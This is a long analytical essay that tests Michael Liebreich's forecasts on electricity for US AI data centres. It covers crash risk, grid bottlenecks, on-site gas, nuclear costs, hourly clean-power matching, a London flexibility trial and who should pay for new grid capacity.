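At the same price, Shah's path also looks slow. More than $700 billion in one year would pay for nearly 12 GW. Even if half of that money is spent abroad or on other things, the rest would pay for close to 6 GW, compared with the 3 GW in his path for 2026. Delay explains some of the gap, because companies pay for chips and buildings before they switch them on, but that capacity should then come online in 2027 and 2028.

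Liebreich has become surer of a crash as the boom has continued. In November 2024 he put the chance of a correction above 50%. By August 2026 he told Mansoor that the chance of avoiding one before 2032 was "as close to zero as I can imagine", and that he worried more about the bond market than about shares. Azhar and Mansoor both expect a correction too. The effect on his forecast depends on when it comes and whether it stops construction. A crash in 2027 could leave the US below 30 GW. One in 2031 might still win him the dinner, but it would come too late to affect the 2030 figure.

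### Is electricity the limit?

Liebreich told Azhar in 2024 that power would be "a constraining issue". AI companies were then ordering sites of 500 to 700 MW and talking about 1 GW and even 5 GW within a few years. Liebreich thought what they planned for 2030 would probably arrive in 2035. Azhar expected a delay of only a couple of years. He said every technology boss believed losing the race would be fatal, so they would pay prices for power that no ordinary customer would consider.

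Azhar also doubted that a shortage of power for the biggest sites would hold back AI as a whole. He argued that even if nobody could train a model larger than GPT-4, businesses would still want many data centres to run models of that class. Liebreich agreed, but pointed out that those would be sites of 100 to 150 MW, much like existing ones. A grid can usually accommodate ten of them in different places more easily than one gigawatt cluster.

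The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that electricity is the limit. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes it as the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing, meaning that more power alone would let companies run more AI. In Northern Virginia data centres wait up to seven years for a supply, and the hyperscalers have chips they can't switch on. Using SemiAnalysis data, CSIS counts over 80 GW of data-centre capacity that could open in the US by 2030, and considers the power sector the biggest risk to it. (It adds that these sites could use over 800 TWh a year, which would take at least 91 GW running without a break.)

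CSIS attributes the shortage to the kinds of power plants America has been building. Total generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and the time of writing, but grid planners count only the capacity they can rely on when demand peaks. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 13% of a solar farm's capacity and 84% of a coal plant's. By that measure, the record 30 GW of solar built in 2024 added about 4 GW. With coal plants closing, reliable capacity has stayed flat or fallen since 2010.

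This is good evidence that power is scarce, but weaker evidence that power will decide how much AI gets built, because developers can afford to pay far more for it. At $100 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity for a 1 GW data centre costs $876 million. Liebreich puts the cost of the site at $60 billion, or $12 billion a year over the five years he expects the chips to last. Doubling the price of power would add only about 7% to the yearly cost. CSIS itself gives the example of xAI, which rented gas generators in Memphis at a much higher cost per unit of electricity and got its site running without waiting for the grid.

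High-bandwidth memory is also scarce, and the IEA expects that shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. A developer without memory chips gains nothing from an extra power line. BloombergNEF has tried to measure the shortage of electricity. *AI数据中心电力需求激增，美国2035年或消耗全国20%用电量*, a Chinese-language article by 卜 on the July forecast, reports a gap of about 19 GW in 2035, after counting on-site gas plants and assuming that the grid keeps expanding at its record pace. That gap is about a tenth of the 194 GW of demand. It would be a serious problem for whoever has to go without, but the US would still have far more data-centre capacity than Liebreich expects.

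Mansoor, who has spent most of the past three years on AI's need for power, also sees a bigger constraint than electricity. He told Liebreich that public opposition would be the main bottleneck over the next five years, ahead of turbines, transformers or a stock-market crash. Some local governments have already suspended approvals for large data centres. A developer can get round a slow grid connection by buying generators, but it still needs permission to install them, and adding a gas plant is unlikely to win over people who already object to the data centre.

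## What does he think should power AI data centres, and who should pay?

Liebreich wants data centres to run mostly on wind, solar and batteries, with a little gas, supplied through a grid that technology companies help pay for. Many developers are instead planning gas plants on their own sites, though they have built few so far. He may well be right that gas costs more in the end, but developers care more about opening early than about the price of power.

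### A manageable total in awkward places

His 45 GW of extra demand is about a third of what the world's aluminium smelters draw. BloombergNEF's 2024 outlook had the US alone adding 400 GW of generation and 60 GW of batteries by 2030, so Liebreich saw little difficulty in meeting the total. The demand is harder to meet because it is concentrated in a few places, continues day and night, and has to be clean if the companies are to keep their climate pledges. Gas can supply constant power and solar can supply clean power to a flexible load, but power that is both constant and clean requires storage, backup or something like a reactor.

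In 2024 data centres took about 20% of the electricity in Northern Virginia, where the local utility had paused new connections for several months in 2022. Their share of Irish electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, and the grid operator closed Dublin to new data centres until 2028. Aldern (2026) reports in *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* that hyperscale sites take at least 10% of the electricity sold in four or more US states.

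### Gas

Gas generators can be installed quickly. In Memphis, xAI used 14 mobile units of 2.5 MW each, which apparently needed no air-quality permit if they stayed for less than a year. Liebreich expected other companies to be tempted to do the same, and to learn "in due course" that running only on fossil fuel costs more than combining renewables and batteries with a little gas. The combined system burns gas only when the renewables and batteries can't meet demand, so its owner buys much less fuel.

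He also advised against building power plants beside data centres. An owner who stays off the grid saves transmission fees but must handle every mismatch between supply and demand. One who connects still has to follow all the grid's rules and, he says, has "achieved nothing by co-locating". This argument leaves out the main attraction, that an on-site plant can start years before the grid connection arrives.

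Plans for such plants have multiplied. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that data centres worldwide had 2 GW of on-site gas power running and about 114 GW planned, with 7.5 GW of the planned capacity under construction. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) put the announced total at 181 GW by November, including 165 GW in the US. These totals deserve the suspicion Liebreich applies to connection queues, because developers can announce gas plants as easily as data centres.

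It is too early to say whether he was right about cost, but cost may not be the deciding factor. At his price for a 1 GW site, a month of use is worth about $1 billion, which is more than the site's electricity costs for a year. A developer who opens one month earlier could therefore pay double for power all year and still make more money. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) likewise calls speed "non-negotiable", because every month of delay defers the return on the chips.

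The same hurry can favour renewables, because gas turbines are on back order. The head of NextEra, a large American power company, said in 2025 that renewables were much faster to build, according to Latitude Media's *Will data center demand extend the life of fossil fuel plants?*. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) forecasts record additions of clean power in the US because of data centres and tax credits. But Mansoor told Liebreich on Cleaning Up that he foresees a bigger revival for gas turbines than for wind and solar over the next five years, since manufacturers are opening new production lines. Liebreich replied that after the crash he expects, the turbines will become available for other uses.

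BloombergNEF forecast in April 2025 that renewables and storage would make up over half of the capacity needed for data centres by 2035, but that fossil fuels would supply almost two-thirds of the extra electricity, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI to Prop Up Fossil Fuels and Slow Emissions Decline, BNEF Says* (2025). The shares differ because a gas plant can run nearly all year, while a solar farm typically produces about a quarter of its maximum output. Much of the fossil power would come from old plants that close late or not at all. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) finds that, if demand is high, existing coal and gas plants will run more in 2030 because little new supply can come online by then. By 2035, either renewables or gas could dominate new construction, depending on prices.

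A data centre that follows Liebreich's advice and connects to the grid may still cause a coal plant to burn more for several years. But BloombergNEF calculates that on-site gas is worse, emitting more per unit of electricity than the grids it would replace. It also calculates that the American plants announced by November 2026 would emit the equivalent of 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if developers built them all. That is 23% of the 1,485 million tonnes the US power industry emitted in 2025, according to Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026). BloombergNEF puts the increase at 10%, probably because it subtracts the emissions the same data centres would have caused by using the grid.

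Developers describe many of these plants as temporary. BloombergNEF warns that once an owner has paid for a plant, it may be cheaper to keep running it after the grid connection arrives. Its remedy is to connect data centres to the grid faster and keep cleaning up the grid, which is close to what Liebreich advised in 2024. (Bloomberg Philanthropies, which funds climate campaigns, commissioned the study.)

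### Nuclear power and the long shots

Liebreich approves of restarting closed reactors, such as the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy its power for 20 years, at a price he considers high but not outrageous. He is less keen on technology companies buying the output of reactors that are already running, because other customers then lose that clean power. For a similar reason, federal regulators rejected Amazon's attempt to take an extra 180 MW from another Pennsylvania plant.

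He expects the companies to get "a nasty surprise" from small modular reactors (SMRs), which manufacturers hope to build in series. These are the prices he compares:

| Source of power | Dollars per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Refurbished reactors in Ontario | Up to 75 |
| Three Mile Island restart, estimated by the bank Jefferies | 110 to 115 |
| New large reactors in the US or Europe | About 180 |
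| SMRs, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank | 109 for the first, 66 for later ones |
| SMRs, according to Liebreich | At least 180 for the first, at least 120 for later ones |

His main evidence is NuScale, once the American SMR company closest to building a plant. It first promised power at $58 per MWh, then raised the price to $89 and cancelled the project. The $89 already included a tax credit worth $30 per MWh and a direct subsidy of $1.4 billion. Liebreich calculates that the price would have been $140 without them, and the plant was still at least five years from opening.

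These prices would matter more to an ordinary utility than to an AI company. Paying $180 instead of $100 would raise a data centre's yearly cost by only about 6%. A hyperscaler could afford that for a few reactors, but it can't buy a reactor that will be ready in 2028.

Mansoor, who has more than half of his thousand engineers working on nuclear power, expects advanced reactors to supply only 500 MW to 1 GW by 2032. Liebreich allows for slightly more, "low single gigawatts", since two or three of the larger designs would be enough. Mansoor expects existing plants to add more than advanced reactors by then. American restarts should provide about 2 GW, and upgrades could add perhaps 200 MW to a reactor that now produces 800 MW.

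Mansoor thinks the industry must build about ten reactors of one design before anyone knows the real price, while Liebreich thinks 20 to 40 is more realistic. Mansoor also thinks the industry could reach the present scale of wind and solar by about 2045, which Liebreich calculates would take 2,000 reactors of 300 MW. They agreed to revisit the question in 2028, when Mansoor will be optimistic if builders have started ten reactors in the US, ten in China and ten elsewhere.

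Liebreich also doubts that reactors suit a grid where wind and solar provide almost free electricity for many hours of the year. A reactor costs nearly as much to own at half power as at full power, so turning it down makes each unit of electricity more expensive. Mansoor asked who would pay for the "insurance" of plants that the grid needs for eight days once every four years. Liebreich would use turbines and engines, burning biofuel if society is rich enough. His argument is the stronger one here, because a reactor is very expensive to keep for rare emergencies. His objection is weaker when a data centre company agrees to buy all of a reactor's output at a fixed price, as Microsoft has done.

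Liebreich thinks fusion and space-based solar power are decades away. Microsoft has a contract with the fusion company Helion, which promised a first plant by 2028. The deal reminds him of a Californian utility's 2009 contract for 200 MW of space-based solar power by 2016. He likes geothermal power, in which he has a commercial interest, and hydroelectric dams. But new dams take a long time to build, and local people would object to a data centre monopolising an old one.

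### Climate pledges and clean-power accounting

At the end of 2024 Google, Microsoft and Meta were promising net-zero emissions by 2030, and Amazon by 2040. The four had contracts for more than 70 GW of renewable capacity, nearly 40% of all such corporate deals. But their electricity use had more than doubled since 2020. Google's emissions had risen by 48% since 2019, and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020. By August 2026 Fortune was reporting that the new gas plants would make the industry's climate goals harder to meet. A company that burns gas in its own plant has to count those emissions as its own, and can't cancel them with certificates for renewable electricity.

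The companies also disagree about what counts as clean. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for corporate emissions, a company can match its consumption with renewable power generated at another time and in another market. Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 MW, or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, and buys that much solar power, all generated in eight hours of daylight. It can count all its electricity as renewable, even though two-thirds of it was used in the other sixteen hours and came from whatever the grid supplied.

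Google and Microsoft want companies to match their electricity use with clean power generated in the same hour and place. Killian Daly of EnergyTag, the group they support, told Liebreich it was absurd that a company could be "solar powered all night long". Meta and Amazon prefer smaller changes to the rules, and one of their allies called EnergyTag's approach "utopian". The looser rule has some merit, since a solar farm that displaces coal in one region may cut emissions more than a battery beside a data centre in another.

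The Protocol's revisers aimed to publish a new text in 2025 and adopt it before the end of 2026. Meanwhile, governments are setting their own conditions. BloombergNEF reports that Irish data centres that bring their own generation must match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable power. This power has to come from new plants, but they don't have to run at the hours when the data centres use electricity. In many parts of the US, developers can speed up a connection by investing in new gas plants, without having to match their demand with renewables.

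Liebreich has since argued for "clean-ish" power, because removing the last few per cent of emissions from a grid costs far more than removing the rest. That seems to count against strict hourly matching, at least if matching makes the power much more expensive.

### Flexibility and the London trial

Engineers have to build a grid for its busiest hours. Steve Smith of National Grid said in Cleaning Up's *Can We Stop Data Centres Breaking The Grid?* (2026) that Britain's transmission system runs at 30 to 35% of its capacity on average. It is probably under strain for less than 100 hours a year, mostly on winter evenings. If a data centre reliably drew less power in those hours, National Grid could connect it with fewer new lines.

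Varun Sivaram, who runs Emerald AI, described three ways to do it. An operator can slow or pause some of the computing, move it to another city, or switch to on-site batteries or generators. In December 2025 Emerald and National Grid tested the first method in London, on a cluster of 96 Nvidia GPUs. Customers' jobs carried labels showing how long they could wait. National Grid and EPRI then sent instructions, scaled down to suit the cluster, based on real events such as a wind farm suddenly failing or football fans putting the kettle on at half-time. Emerald's software slowed the jobs that could wait and left the urgent ones alone.

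NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* reports that the cluster went through 22 such events and met all of its more than 200 power targets. In an emergency test, it cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. These are good results, but they come from interested parties. National Grid, which sponsors the podcast, has invested in Emerald. The trial was also tiny. By the essay's figures for Nvidia's racks, 96 GPUs draw roughly 160 kilowatts, so a 1 GW site would draw about 6,000 times as much. EPRI had already cut the load of an Oracle data centre in Phoenix by 25% at peak demand, according to Latitude Media's *The mechanics of data center flexibility*. Sivaram planned a 100 MW site for later in 2026.

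Liebreich does not object to batteries or backup generators, but he doubts that owners will slow their computers while other work is waiting. Mansoor answered that an owner may have to choose between opening in three years with a site that slows down a little five times a year, and opening in five years with one that never slows down. In his example, a grid with room for 2 GW of inflexible demand might take 6 GW if the data centres gave up six hours a year.

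The reply is convincing for a site still waiting for a connection. Cutting power by 25% for 100 hours a year loses the equivalent of 25 hours of full use, or about $34 million on a site that costs $12 billion a year. Opening two years sooner gains $24 billion worth of use. Even if the owner could avoid most of the loss from a delay by buying the chips later, the delay would still cost far more than the cuts. Liebreich's objection makes more sense for a site that already has all the power it needs, because its owner gains little by cutting its use.

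Data centre owners may not need to slow their computers. In 2016 Microsoft got cheaper power from a Wyoming utility by letting the utility use its data centre's backup generators when needed, which saved the utility from building another power plant. Liebreich thinks such deals should be normal. But BloombergNEF cautions that most policies for faster grid connections are too new to measure how much time they save.

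### Green giants

Liebreich edited and helped to write the 2021 paper on "green giants", which he launched at the Glasgow climate conference. He explained in Cleaning Up's *Inside Europe's Largest AI Data Centre* (2025) that two investors behind Start Campus, the developer at Sines, wanted the paper to promote very large sites outside the main cities. One of the investors, Davidson Kempner, now sponsors the podcast.

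The Sines campus is on the site of an old coal-fired power station and has inherited its transmission lines, seawater cooling system and permits to take water from the sea. Robert Dunn, the chief executive, said seawater cooling would bring the site's power usage effectiveness down to 1.1, from about 1.3 for ordinary data centres. He put the power saving at 20 to 30%, though those ratios imply about 15%. The backup generators run on hydrogenated vegetable oil, with enough stored for 24 hours, and they kept the site running during the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

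The location of the Sines campus supports Liebreich's argument for reusing old industrial sites. Sines is weaker evidence that a giant data centre can run on renewables, because only the first building was operating when he visited, and its 29 MW would be about 2.5% of the finished campus's capacity. The essay describes Sines as powered by wind and solar, supported by batteries. Dunn said it buys its electricity through the grid and through contracts with renewable generators, which he counts as 100% renewable, though he admitted there are "various different ways that you can cut that". Matching the campus's consumption to renewable generation hour by hour would be a much harder test by 2030, when the other buildings are due.

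Dunn also said that speed counts for at least half of his customers' decision, and that they give about equal weight to cost and to whether the building will suit future chips.

### Who should pay?

Liebreich concludes that governments should attract data centres with fast grid connections rather than cheap power, and charge them a lot for the speed. On Cleaning Up he criticised the British energy secretary for offering discounted power in Scotland, which other customers would have to subsidise, without speeding up the bureaucracy. Mansoor agreed that hyperscalers would rather have a connection in two years than a discount.

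New demand can make electricity cheaper for everybody, because a grid's costs are largely fixed and more customers can share them. Liebreich's *Make Electricity Cheap Again!* gives the example of a system where fixed costs make up half the average bill. It calculates that if demand doubles while peak demand rises by only 50%, the average bill falls by 25%. That figure looks like a mistake. If fixed costs rise in line with the peak, they go up by 50% but are spread over twice as much electricity, so the fixed half of the bill falls by a quarter and the whole bill by 12.5%. Bills still fall, but by half as much as he says, and the saving depends on data centres staying flexible when the grid is busy.

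A grid company also risks building for data centres that never come. The same article lists the "dash to attract data centres" among the causes of high power prices. Liebreich would keep grid charges flat while companies build, cover the shortfall from a special account, and repay the account when demand arrives. He took this design from the funding of Germany's hydrogen pipelines, where he expects the account to end in a write-off because the customers won't appear, but he is confident that electricity demand will appear eventually. His confidence is reasonable for a country as a whole, but less so for a line built to serve one speculative campus.

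Making developers commit money first would be safer. According to BloombergNEF, Ohio Power's tariff for large customers cut its list of proposed demand from more than 30 GW to 13 GW.

Anthropic pledged in February 2026 not to drive up local power prices, and in March the Trump administration published a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge for the hyperscalers. S&P Global (2026) reported that in April a bipartisan group of governors still asked PJM to help protect other customers from data-centre costs.

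A company can pay for its own substation and power lines, but compensating people for indirect costs is harder. Rissman and Gimon (2026) argue in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills* that data centres will raise other people's bills by staying off the grid and burning gas. An off-grid site contributes nothing to the network's fixed costs and competes with homes and power stations for gas. Liebreich similarly worried that a large site makes electricians, plumbers and transformers scarcer and more expensive for every other business nearby.

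These costs feed local opposition. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) describes that opposition as rising along with data centre forecasts. Liebreich takes the complaints about air, water and prices at face value. Mansoor thinks fear of AI itself matters more, and points to the American graduates who booed speakers for mentioning it. Mansoor wants developers to lower local property taxes and pay for schools, and said that revenue from a data centre in Louisiana was already funding bonuses for teachers. When he added that AI would do most good for education and health in countries like Bangladesh, Liebreich replied that people in Virginia, with their soaring electricity prices, wouldn't care.
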